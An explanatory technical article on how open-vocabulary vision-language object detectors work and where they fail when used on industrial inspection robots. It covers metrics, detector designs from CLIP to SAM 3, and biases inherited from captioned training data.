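# Zero-shot vision-language models as object detectors for inspection robots: biases, errors and reliability

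## What does an inspection robot ask of its object detector?

An inspection robot is a mobile machine, usually a four-legged walker or a drone, that carries cameras and other sensors around an industrial site to check its condition. It needs an object detector, which is software that locates and names certain objects in an image. For most of the field's history, a detector could use only the names on a list that its developers fixed before training. An open-vocabulary detector instead accepts names as text when it is used. It is built on a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together so that it can compare the two. Many current vision-language models descend from OpenAI's CLIP, Google's ALIGN and Microsoft's Florence, all from 2021. An operator can type "oil puddle" and the robot will try to detect oil puddles, even if the detector was never trained on images with oil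 puddles marked in them. Researchers call this zero-shot use.

A zero-shot vision-language model can be prompted to detect any object, but this flexibility introduces its own kinds of error, and how much they matter depends on the robot's task.

### The inspection round

On an inspection round, the robot follows a planned route, stops at set points, takes pictures and readings, and sends them for analysis. In one example, from the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum*, Péter Fankhauser, head of the Swiss company ANYbotics, told its four-legged robot ANYmal to climb a four-metre scaffold and read a gas pressure gauge. The robot walked up the steps, photographed the display, extracted the reading and sent it to Fankhauser's laptop. Plants have many such instruments. Google DeepMind (2026) lists thermometers, pressure gauges and chemical sight glasses (windows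 that show the liquid inside a vessel) among those that need constant monitoring.

Companies already pay for robotic inspection. In October 2026 ANYbotics began delivering ANYmal X, a version of its robot built for places where gas could explode, to the energy company Equinor and the chemicals company DSM-Firmenich. According to MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026), the robot's software schedules the rounds, links each measurement to a specific pump, valve or other piece of equipment, and sends the findings to the plant's maintenance system. ANYbotics reports that its existing robots carry out more than 120,000 autonomous inspections a month for over 50 customers. This is well beyond the scale of a trial, though the count is the company's own and includes heat, sound and gas readings as well as pictures.

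The link to language is most explicit in a competing product, the four-legged Spot from the American company Boston Dynamics. The company's *Spot unlocks more insights about overall site health with new AI-based inspections* describes how Spot photographs points of interest and software then checks each image against prepared prompts, for instance for spills or missing fire extinguishers. The answer can be a yes or no, a number, a percentage or a line of text. An open-vocabulary detector marks places in the picture instead, but it too depends on matching images with words. Since April 2026 Boston Dynamics has run the service for enrolled customers on Google's Gemini models. Customers act on the results, and an article on the company's website credits the Spots at the tyre maker Michelin with 72 work orders. However, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) require the buyer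 to acknowledge that the vision-language model may be wrong and that someone should verify its output independently before making decisions on it.

Operators know more in advance about some of the things a robot has to find than about others. A gauge or a fire extinguisher has a known location and appearance, so the robot only has to check its state or whether it is still there. With damage, the operator knows what kind to look for but seldom its exact location or shape. Automation World (2026) shows an ANYmal scanning the bottom of an electric-arc furnace with a thermal camera for liquid steel working its way into the heat-resistant lining. Other things should not be on site at all. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* describes how Spot, on detecting a person during a patrol, pauses, switches on its lights, takes pictures, raises an alert and resumes its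 route. This works only because someone thought of people in advance, and nobody may have thought of a ladder left leaning on a hot pipe.

### Why a fixed list falls short

A fixed-list detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around objects of chosen kinds. Two standard collections, Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, cover 20 and 80 kinds. In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) point out that training images also contain many objects that nobody boxed, and that the detector learns to treat these as background. If hundreds of training photographs contain unmarked gas cylinders, the detector learns to ignore gas cylinders and might miss one on an inspection round. It might also mistake an unlisted object for a listed one, such as a gas cylinder for a fire extinguisher. Joseph and colleagues cite tests by Dhamija and colleagues in which good detectors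 gave unknown objects the name of a known kind, often with very high probability.

Operators can retrain a detector to find an object they foresee by collecting and labelling pictures of it, which is laborious, but they cannot collect pictures of an object that nobody foresees. Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, attribute the poor adaptability of older robot models to this reliance on small datasets made for one task.

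Researchers offer two solutions, open-world and zero-shot detection, but the terms have become confused. As Joseph and colleagues originally defined it, an open-world detector finds the kinds of object it knows and marks any other object as "unknown". A person then names the unknowns that matter and supplies examples, and the detector adds them to its list without training from scratch. Firoozi and colleagues define zero-shot as performing a task without prior examples or dedicated training data for it. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes the approaches by their output. One only flags an object as unfamiliar, while zero-shot detection also names its kind.

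The confusion over "open-world" comes from later papers. *CountGD++* (2025), a paper on counting objects in images, notes that recent work on detection uses the term for models that find objects they weren't trained on from a text prompt, so the user must still name the object. If a plant manager buys such a detector, it can look for a ladder on a pipe when someone asks for it, but may not report the ladder otherwise.

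### How to grade a detector

For each image, a detector outputs a list of boxes. Each box is a rectangle that should fit tightly around one object, with a name and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator or developer chooses a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The score need not equal the chance that the detection is right. People tend to read it as the probability that the box contains an object, which is also how *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) describes it.

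An evaluator grades the detector's boxes by comparing them with boxes that people drew. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes match: it is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two square boxes, each 100 pixels wide, are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33.

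*A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021) sets out the usual conditions for a correct detection: the score passes the threshold, the name matches, and the IoU exceeds a set minimum, often 0.5. An unreported target is a miss, and a report of a target that isn't there is a false alarm. Under these rules, a box shifted halfway off a leaking flange counts as both, because it marks the wrong place and leaves the leak without a correct detection. A technician looking at the picture would probably still see the leak, so for some inspections the benchmark rule is stricter than the work requires.

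Suppose that a round passes 10 real hazards, and that the detector makes 12 reports, of which 8 are right. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector found, 8 of 10, or 80%. The round produced four false alarms and two misses. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, as in this invented but typical pattern:

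| Threshold | Reports | Right | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 86% | 60% |
| Middle (the round above) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| Loose | 25 | 9 | 16 | 1 | 36% | 90% |

Specificity is the share of target-free cases that the detector correctly reports as empty, which neither of these numbers measures. The natural unit to count is a whole image, because there is no sensible limit to the number of empty rectangles one could draw in a picture. If the same round included 100 hazard-free pictures and the four false alarms fell in four of them, specificity was 96%. With 1,000 hazard-free pictures and the same specificity, the detector would raise 40 false alarms beside its 8 correct reports, and precision would fall from 67% to 17%. Precision measured on a test set with many hazards is therefore a poor guide to precision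 in a plant where most pictures show nothing wrong.

Research papers mostly report average precision (AP). To compute it, an evaluator plots precision against recall across all confidence thresholds, takes the area under the curve for each kind of object, and averages the areas (*Cognitive-YOLO*, 2025). AP is 1 when the detector finds every real object and ranks them all above every false alarm. If the detector misses one hazard in ten at every threshold, AP cannot exceed 0.9. AP is useful for comparing detectors, but a robot runs at one threshold, and two detectors with equal AP can perform quite differently there. Average recall (AR) leaves out ranking. It measures the fraction of real objects that the detector's boxes cover, given a fixed number of boxes per image, averaged over a range of IoU thresholds. A detector with high AR and low AP draws boxes in the right places but labels or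 ranks them badly.

### Finding, ruling out and noticing

A team that wants its robot to "detect hazards" may mean any of three jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Open-vocabulary detectors are built to find named objects. The operator supplies either a query, which is text naming one target, or a query set, which is all the names given at once, and the detector draws a box around each object that matches. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, note that this suits targets known in advance, as when a user asks a robot to "find the bottle". Precision and recall measure how well the detector performs this task.

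An empty result does not establish that a target is absent, because it has several possible causes. The walkway may be clear, but a puddle may also lie behind a pump, or its box may have scored just under the threshold. The reliability of an empty result depends on recall and on how common the target is. For example, if a detector with 80% recall and 96% specificity inspects 1,000 valves in plain view, of which 100 leak, it reports no leak for 20 leaking valves and 864 sound ones. About 2% of the valves it passes as sound are therefore leaking, compared with 10% of all valves before the inspection. This reduces the risk considerably, but is not enough for a plant that needs certainty about each valve.

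Detecting an object that nobody named is another task. *OOVDet* (2026) divides objects into three groups: kinds the detector trained on, kinds it never saw in training but whose names the user defines beforehand, and everything else. Zero-shot detection extends what a detector can find from the first group to the second. The ladder on the hot pipe belongs to the third group unless the user adds "ladder" to the list of names.

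Open-world detectors in the original sense are designed to find unknown objects, but they still miss most of them. The detector of Zhang and colleagues finds between 29.8% and 43.5% of unknown objects at an IoU of 0.5, depending on the benchmark and task. The strongest earlier detectors found 13.2% to 31.9% on the same tasks. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) had found that older systems commonly gave unknown objects a known name, which is the error they were designed to prevent. These tests use everyday photographs, and results in a refinery could be better or worse.

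In the detector that Zhang and colleagues started from, 61% of the unknown objects on one benchmark task already had a well-placed box labelled "unknown", but the box was dropped from the final selection because patches of background scored higher. Much of the difficulty was therefore in choosing which boxes to keep, and only part of it was in locating the objects.

### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

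Equinor operates Northern Lights, a site on Norway's west coast that receives carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. Nobody normally works there, and the control room is half an hour away. ANYbotics' *ANYmal deployed at Northern Lights CCS Facility* includes warning of dangerous carbon dioxide levels and reducing unnecessary callouts among the robot's purposes. These two goals conflict for the robot's gas sensor, and they would also conflict for a camera that looks for hazards. After a false alarm, someone spends an hour travelling there and back, plus the time on site. A missed hazard remains until a later round catches it or it does harm.

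False alarms are also easier to discover than misses. The technician who answers a false alarm sees that nothing is wrong and can record the error, but the robot logs a miss as an ordinary clean stop. A site that reviews only its alerts will therefore undercount its misses. *ANYbotics begins delivery of legged inspection robot built for explosive atmospheres* (Dotson, 2026) relays an ANYbotics estimate that undetected equipment failures cost companies roughly $1.4 trillion a year in downtime. ANYbotics sells inspection robots, and its estimate does not separate out the failures that a camera could have seen.

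False alarms still matter. If all 120,000 monthly inspections that ANYbotics reports were picture checks for a hazard that was not there, a specificity of 96% would yield 4,800 false alarms a month, nearly a hundred per customer. People who receive that many may stop reading alarms and miss the correct ones.

When the robot checks for missing equipment, a false detection is worse than a missed one, the reverse of the case for leaks. If the detector overlooks a fire extinguisher that is on its hook, someone makes an unnecessary trip to check. If the extinguisher is gone and the detector mistakes a red pipe cap for it, the robot logs no problem and the hook stays empty. A cautious operator would therefore set a low confidence threshold for leaks and a high one for extinguishers.

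## How does a model trained on captioned images draw a box around an object it was never taught?

Open-vocabulary detectors learn the names of objects mostly from hundreds of millions of captioned images, which cover a vast range of things but do not mark where anything is. They learn to draw boxes from much smaller collections in which people marked objects by hand. A detector can find a valve even if nobody ever boxed one for it, because it has learned from captions what the word "valve" looks like in an image and from other boxed objects roughly where an object's edges are.

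Errors can occur at four points in this process. The detector may make no proposal for the valve, and no later step can recover it. It may draw a poor box that cuts off the handwheel or includes half the pipework. It may give a good box the wrong name. It may also get the box and the name right but score the detection below the threshold or below worse boxes. Different designs are prone to different errors.

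### Learning from captions

OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN learn by matching images with their captions. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes training on 400 million pairs. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion images with their alt-text, the short description a web page attaches to an image. They cleaned the data only lightly, and one of their sample captions reads "thumbnail for version as of 21".

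Each model has two neural networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and image and text embeddings have the same number of entries. To compare an image with a text, the software scales each embedding to a vector of length 1, multiplies the two entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

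In one training step, the software takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. The results fill a matrix with N rows and N columns, and the true pairs lie on its diagonal. ALIGN's batches held 16,384 pairs, so each matrix had about 268 million entries, of which only 16,384 belonged to true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal relative to the others, and this is why researchers call it contrastive. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For matching images to captions, ALIGN's loss is:

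L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/σ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j. The fraction is the true caption's share of the total over all N captions for an image, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 100%. A second term has the same form but uses the true image's share over all N images for each caption. ALIGN minimises the sum of the two terms.

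The temperature σ controls how sharply the competition separates nearly equal candidates. Dividing the similarities by a small σ multiplies them by a large number, which widens the gaps between close ones. Both models learn the temperature during training, and CLIP's developers capped the multiplier at 100.

This loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even when it fits the image. If two images show gate valves, training pushes each one away from the other's caption. In *Florence*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that 350 million of the 900 million image-caption pairs they had collected for Microsoft's model had the same caption as another pair. They changed the loss so that all images with the same caption count as correct matches for it.

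### From a similarity to a name

To name a region of an image, the software compares the region's embedding with the embedding of each query. For example, a region might have cosine similarities of 0.27 with "valve", 0.25 with "pipe" and 0.22 with "ladder". Multiplying by 100 gives 27, 25 and 22. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. The shares are about 88% for valve, 12% for pipe and 1% for ladder, which add up to 100% before rounding.

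If this were a training image captioned "valve", its loss would be 0.13. If the caption were "pipe", the loss would be 2.13, and training on the image would change the encoders much more.

The shares depend heavily on the multiplier. With 10 in place of 100, the same similarities would give 41%, 34% and 25%. Because the shares must add up to 100%, they also depend on which names are on the list. If the operator leaves "valve" off the list, "pipe" receives 95% for the same region, although its similarity is still 0.25.

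### From whole images to regions

CLIP and ALIGN each turn a whole picture into one embedding, which may match "a valve in a pump room" but does not give the valve's position, so neither model outputs a box. Researchers built systems to get around this between 2021 and 2024. Those systems are no longer the strongest detectors, but the methods in use today come from them.

CLIP often misnames objects even when it is given the correct boxes. In *RegionCLIP*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave it the correct boxes for objects in LVIS, a detection benchmark with 1,203 kinds of object, and tested only whether it could name them. It was right 19% of the time, compared with 60% on whole pictures from ImageNet, which has a similar number of categories. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to CLIP's training on whole images, which never links a word to a particular region, and to the loss of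 context when an object is cropped from its surroundings. LVIS also contains small and partly hidden objects, which may account for some of the drop.

Yuan and colleagues enabled Florence to find objects by adding a detection head, a smaller network that predicts boxes from the image encoder's output. They trained it on about 9 million images with 33 million boxes, some labelled by people and some automatically. For the zero-shot tests, they ignored the names of the boxed objects, so the head learned only to separate objects from background. They also froze the image encoder, which kept this training from disturbing the match between images and text. On a new picture, the head proposes unlabelled boxes, known as class-agnostic proposals, and Florence names each one by comparing it with the queries.

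Yuan and colleagues tried this on 11 small datasets and compared it with a conventional detector fine-tuned on each. These are five of the results, with AP multiplied by 100, as is usual in research papers:

| Dataset | Florence, zero-shot | Conventional detector, 5-shot fine-tuning | Conventional detector, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 53.3 | 10.8 | 61.8 |
| Wildfire smoke | 48.7 | 14.2 | 58.7 |
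| Thermal images | 46.9 | 54.9 | 75.9 |
| Blood cells | 15.3 | 40.6 | 62.6 |
| Chess pieces | 13.4 | 57.3 | 80.7 |

Florence beat the conventional detector on 7 of the 11 datasets when that detector had only a handful of examples (the 5-shot column). With the full training sets, the conventional detector won on all but one. Potholes are the closest of these targets to inspection work, and Florence's score on them without any examples was close to the score from full fine-tuning. Its low score on chess pieces probably comes more from wrong names than from missing boxes, because the pieces stand out clearly from the board.

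### Cropping and scoring

A few months earlier, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation*, had tried the most direct way to combine boxes with CLIP. They trained a network to propose boxes using the 866 more common kinds of object in LVIS and held out the 337 rare kinds. For each picture, they cropped up to 1,000 proposed boxes, resized the crops to 224 by 224 pixels and used CLIP to name the objects in them.

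This method reached an AP of 18.9 on the rare kinds of object, compared with 12.3 for a conventional detector trained on labelled examples of them. Across all kinds it did worse, with 17.7 against the conventional detector's 25.4. (The LVIS scores given here for Gu and colleagues measure the accuracy of object outlines instead of boxes.) CLIP's captions therefore helped most where labelled examples were scarce, and ordinary labelled training was still better for common objects.

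Cropping causes two kinds of naming error. Resizing every crop to a square squashes long, thin objects, so a ladder may look like a grating. When a crop contains several things, CLIP may name the most conspicuous one. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the corner of an aquarium determined the name of the whole region.

CLIP also ranked boxes poorly, sometimes giving its highest scores to boxes that covered only part of an object. Training on captions does not penalise this, because a close-up of half a valve is still a picture of a valve. To improve the ranking, Gu and colleagues combined CLIP's score with an objectness score, the proposal network's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object. AP rose from 13.0 to 18.9 on rare kinds and from 9.2 to 17.7 on all kinds. The proposals and CLIP's similarities were the same in both runs, so the gain came from better ranking.

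### How unfamiliar objects become background

A proposal network has the same trouble with unlabelled objects as a fixed-list detector. During training, any candidate box that overlaps no labelled object counts as background, even if it contains an unlabelled gas cylinder. Florence ignores the names of the labelled objects, but this doesn't solve the problem because nobody drew a box around the gas cylinder.

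As a result, the network may propose no box for the object, or it may propose one but rank it poorly. Gu and colleagues calculated objectness as one minus the background score, then took the square root of its product with CLIP's score. Suppose CLIP gives a region 0.88 for "valve", but the proposal network has learned to treat valves as background and gives the region an objectness of 0.04. The combined score is 0.19, so a threshold of 0.3 would discard a correctly boxed and named detection.

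How much this matters in practice is less clear. Gu and colleagues measured how well the proposals covered the rare objects in LVIS. With 1,000 proposals per image, average recall was 55.6 for a network trained without labels for rare objects and 57.0 for one trained with them. The missing labels accounted for less than two points, and most of the shortfall was common to both networks. By contrast, Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) argue in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* that the proposal network limits performance on new objects.

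The LVIS result is reassuring only for objects that resemble the labelled ones. The rare kinds in LVIS are mostly compact objects with clear edges, and the network was trained to box 866 other kinds. An oil stain or a patch of corrosion has no clear edge, so a network trained on objects like cups and chairs may not propose a box for it.

### Copying CLIP into a detector

Running CLIP on every crop took about 630 times as long as running an ordinary detector. Gu and colleagues avoided this with distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a slower "teacher". Their student, ViLD, processes the picture once and produces an embedding for each proposed region. Training pulls these embeddings towards the text embeddings of the labelled kinds, and also pulls each one towards the embedding that CLIP gives the corresponding crop. After training, the detector no longer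 needs CLIP's image encoder.

The second part counteracts the background problem. A proposal around an unlabelled gas cylinder still has a CLIP embedding, which should lie near that of the text "gas cylinder", and the student learns from it. The effect was large on MS-COCO, with training on 48 kinds of object and testing on 17 others. On the unseen kinds, a version trained with text embeddings alone scored an AP of 5.9, compared with 27.6 for ViLD and 26.3 for running CLIP on crops. The crops came from a proposal network trained on the same 48 kinds, so CLIP's score indicates that the network produced usable proposals for many of the unseen objects. The text-only version evidently misnamed these objects or classified them as background.

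The two parts of the training also trade off against each other. When Gu and colleagues raised the weight on copying CLIP from 0.05 to 1.0, AP rose from 12.9 to 17.3 on rare kinds of object but fell from 31.7 to 25.1 on frequent ones. Replacing CLIP with ALIGN, a stronger teacher model, and using a larger detector helped more than any weighting, raising AP on rare kinds to 26.3.

ViLD's most common failure was still missing objects. It misnamed objects less often, and sometimes the box was poor too, as when it boxed half a waffle iron and labeled it a calculator.

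RegionCLIP instead changes what the image encoder learns. Zhong and colleagues extracted several thousand object names from image captions and put each into a short sentence such as "A photo of a kite". A proposal network supplied regions from the training images, and CLIP matched each region to the closest sentence. The researchers then trained a new encoder on these region-sentence pairs with the same kind of contrastive loss CLIP uses for whole images. On LVIS, the resulting detector beat the best earlier one by 2.2 points of AP on unseen kinds of object.

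Nobody checked the pairs by hand, so a wrong name from CLIP became a training label. If CLIP tends to call pressure gauges clocks, RegionCLIP will learn from gauges labelled as clocks. RegionCLIP's boxes still come from a separate proposal network, which can miss an object, as ViLD's can.

### Detection without a proposal stage

Minderer and colleagues removed the proposal network. Their detector, OWL-ViT, uses a Vision Transformer, an image encoder that divides a picture into square patches and computes an embedding for each. CLIP-style models combine these embeddings into one for the whole picture, but OWL-ViT keeps them separate and uses each to predict one box and one embedding to compare with the queries. Each box starts centred on its patch, and the network then shifts and resizes it. A picture of 768 by 768 pixels with patches 32 pixels wide yields 576 candidate boxes.

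The text encoder processes each query separately and independently of the image encoder, so the software can compute the text embeddings once, reuse them for every picture, and search for thousands of names at a time. The query can also be an image embedding. Minderer and colleagues suggest this for specialised technical parts, which are easier to photograph than to describe. With one example picture of each unseen kind of object, OWL-ViT reached an AP of 41.8 on MS-COCO at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 26.0 for the best earlier method.

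OWL-ViT also replaces the softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, separately for each query. According to *Video OWL-ViT* (2023), which extends the model to video, the detector first shifts and scales each similarity by learned amounts, and it is trained with a sigmoid loss. Suppose that, for the valve region, the detector subtracts 0.26 from each similarity and multiplies the result by 100. The scores are then 0.73 for valve, 0.27 for pipe and 0.02 for ladder. If the operator leaves "valve" off the list, "pipe" still scores 0.27, whereas a softmax would give it 95%.

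The change also affects training. Minderer and colleagues give each training image its own list of names, which includes objects that annotators marked as present, objects they confirmed as absent, and enough randomly chosen names to bring the absent ones to at least 50. Training penalises a match between a patch showing an unlabelled gas cylinder and the name "gas cylinder" only if that name is on the image's list. The detector is therefore trained much less to treat unlabelled objects as general background. It reached an AP of 31.2 on rare LVIS categories, for which it had seen no boxes.

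Without a proposal stage, no separate network can reject a valve before the model compares it with the queries. The valve can still be missed, for example if every patch that covers it produces a box around the larger pipe beside it. Small objects are most at risk of being missed. When software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 768, each patch covers an area about 167 pixels across in the original, and a small gauge may share its patch with several other things. Wrong names and poor rankings both arise when the model compares patches with text, because the same similarity determines the name and the score.

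Google's OWLv2 keeps the basic design but also trains on a very large set of web images that an earlier OWL-ViT model labelled automatically. This gives the detector far more example boxes to learn from, but it may also learn the earlier model's mistakes.

Separate text encoding also makes fast detectors possible. Sapkota and Karkee (2025) explain in *Object detection with multimodal large vision-language models* that the YOLO family divides an image into a grid and predicts boxes and probabilities for each cell. YOLO-World and YOLOE are open-vocabulary versions. An operator can choose the query set before the round, and the software then computes the text embeddings and builds them into the detector, so the robot doesn't need to run a text encoder. This saves time but fixes the list for that round. If the robot needs to look for a ladder that was not on the list, someone has to prepare the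 detector again. Small networks are also faster, but they tend to be worse at telling similar objects apart and at finding small ones, so the likely errors are wrong names and missing boxes.

### Combining words and image before scoring

In OWL-ViT, the words have no influence on the image embeddings. Other detectors fuse text and image features before scoring. GLIP (2021) joins all the object names into one text and links each phrase to a region, which is called phrase grounding. *Grounding DINO* (2023) combines the same kind of training with DINO, a strong fixed-list detector. During fusion, the network can give more weight to the parts of the picture that relate to the words, and the words can affect where it draws boxes.

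Fusion therefore means that finding and naming objects are no longer separate steps. An error in processing a query may put boxes in the wrong places as well as give them the wrong names, and names that share one text can influence each other. Fusion is also slower because, as Minderer and colleagues point out, a model that fuses early has to process the image again for each new query. Their detector scored 31.2 on rare LVIS objects against GLIP's 17.1, but the two had different training data and image encoders, so the comparison does not show that separate encoding is more accurate.

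Meta's SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) is now the strongest argument for fusion. It takes a short noun phrase, an example box or both, and returns an outline of every matching object. One encoder processes the image and the phrase, and a fusion stage then adjusts the image features according to the phrase. A set of learned slots searches the adjusted features, and each slot proposes a box and a score for whether the box's contents match the phrase.

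SAM 3 adds a separate presence score. Carion and colleagues argue that recognising a thing often takes context from the whole picture, while placing a box depends on local detail, and that making each slot do both creates a conflict. They therefore added a presence token, a learned element whose score estimates only whether the named thing is anywhere in the image. Each slot estimates whether its own box matches, assuming that the thing is present. The final score is the product of the two. If a slot gives a box 0.8, the final score is 0.72 when the presence score is 0.9, and 0.04 when it is 0.05.

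The model multiplies the score of every box for a phrase by the same presence score, so a wrong presence score does not change the boxes' order but can push them all below the threshold. A robot that photographs three leaking flanges could lose all three detections at once. Whether the presence score prevents false alarms depends on how well it works on pictures without the target.

SAM 3's training data is also checked for unlabelled objects. For each phrase and image, human annotators or AI models check whether the existing outlines cover every instance. If any are missing, a person corrects the outlines. The training set also includes hard negatives, which are phrases for absent things that are easy to confuse with something in the picture. The high-quality part of the data contains 52 million outlines and 4 million different phrases. Without training on LVIS, SAM 3 reached an AP of 48.8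 on that benchmark, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. Carion and colleagues found that the image encoder, the presence score and the hard negatives each contributed, so fusion alone does not explain the result.

### Boxes written as text

General vision-language models can locate an object without a detection head. They answer questions about a picture by generating text, which can include the coordinates of a box. Microsoft's Florence-2 worked this way, unlike the proposal-based Florence. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 do so now.

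In an example from Arena Pro's *Qwen-VL VLMs for zero- and few-shot object detection*, from Jamk University of Applied Sciences in Finland, Qwen3-VL responds to a photograph of a cat with the label "cat" and the numbers 217, 112, 920 and 956. These are the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, one step on this scale is 4 pixels. That hardly matters for a cat, but a crack 8 pixels wide spans only two steps. Sapkota and Karkee's review of detection with large vision-language models also lists precise localisation among the models' weaknesses.

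These models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so they can draw different boxes on the same picture. The Jamk team asked three versions of Qwen3-VL to find all the sheep's heads in a photograph of a flock, ten times each with different random seeds. A mid-sized version that reasons before answering missed an obvious sheep in the foreground in 8 of the 10 runs. The largest version found all the most obvious sheep in every run, though its boxes in the background were less accurate. An inspection could therefore pass once and fail when repeated, even if nothing in the plant has changed.

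A second test separates errors in the boxes from errors in the names. The team gave the models 4,000 pictures of wooden planks and asked for eight kinds of defect, such as cracks and dead knots. Without examples, the largest version drew 8,203 boxes. About 45% of them overlapped a labelled defect with an IoU of at least 0.5, and about 52% of those had the right name, so overall precision was 23%. True precision is probably somewhat higher, because the dataset contains stray labels that mark nothing. The model also gave no usable answer for 65 pictures, either because it never finished reasoning or because its answer was in the wrong format. An inspection robot's software has to treat these cases as failed checks, because an empty result would look the same as a clean plank.

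Google's *Spatial reasoning*, the documentation for Gemini Robotics ER 2, shows an example format for a detected object with a label and four coordinates but no confidence score. Without a score, the operator has no number to rank detections by or compare with a threshold. The prompt could ask for one, but the model would generate it as text, as it does the label. One of Google's example prompts also limits the answer to 10 items, which in a crowded pump room could leave out the object that matters to the inspection.

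### What robots use in 2026

There appears to be no public count of which detectors inspection robots use. The clearest commercial case is Spot's Gemini-based inspection service, which can answer in words or numbers and so may never draw a box. Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, its current Gemini model for robots, on 30 July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) emphasises the model's ability to understand video, use software tools and coordinate several robots.

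The designs differ in speed, which limits the tasks each one suits. The largest Qwen3-VL took 90 to 200 seconds per picture of the sheep, running on two servers with a total of five data-centre chips. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds for a picture with more than 100 detected objects, but on an Nvidia H200, a chip much more powerful than a walking robot normally carries. A delay of minutes is tolerable when a robot photographs a gauge and sends the picture elsewhere for analysis, but a robot that must stop when a person steps into its path needs a small, fast detector on board.

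Arena Pro also suggests using general models to label training pictures for conventional detectors, and Sapkota and Karkee expect future systems to combine both types. A plant could have a large model label a few thousand of its own photographs, ask a technician to correct the labels, and train a small detector on them. The small detector would run quickly and return a score for every box, but it would detect only a fixed list of object types, and any defect that both the large model and the technician missed would count as background in its training.

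## Which biases come from the training images and captions?

Detectors learn mostly from captions that people wrote to sell, share or illustrate something, and few of those captions describe sites like refineries. A detector tends to do worse on objects that captions seldom mention, that are away from their usual surroundings, or that look small in the image. Words written in the scene can lead it to misname an object. Its accuracy on an object can also vary with whether a man or a woman is in the image.

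Researchers have measured most of these biases in CLIP-style models that label whole images, and some of them in detectors that draw boxes. Of the experiments below, the closest to an inspection round is a benchmark with an industrial category. Any conclusions about plants drawn from the other experiments are inferences.

### Things that captions rarely mention

During contrastive training, the encoders learn what a ladder looks like from images whose captions mention one. The web has many captioned images of ladders but probably far fewer of spectacle blinds (steel plates that close off a pipe), and most of those probably come from companies selling new ones. Captioned images of corroded spectacle blinds on working pipes are rarer still.

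Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much rarity matters. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each one occurred in the training data of CLIP models. The training sets ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model also found the thing in the picture. Across ten CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

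accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pairs)

Suppose that b, the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in training pairs, is 10 percentage points (an invented value). The model's accuracy would then be 30 points lower on a part that appears in 1,000 training pairs than on one that appears in a million. Raising accuracy on the rarer part by 10 points would take 9,000 more pairs, and the next 10 points would take another 90,000.

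Udandarao and colleagues checked whether models recognize common things well only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but the models still recognized common things better than rare ones. So did models trained entirely on computer-generated pictures and captions.

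More than two-thirds of the concepts hardly occurred in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Some of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than rarity, since a wormsnake is harder to tell from related snakes than a teapot is from a kettle.

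Switching to a model trained on a different web collection may not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them. Concept frequencies in the four training sets had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97. Captions also leave things out. For example, a photograph captioned "our team on site" does little to link the relief valve in the background to its name. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and picture shared none of the listed concepts.

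*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same trend across the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, though some common kinds also scored badly. Showing the model rare concepts more often during training raised accuracy on them and barely reduced accuracy on common ones. This is useful to developers, but it can't help with parts that are missing from the training data.

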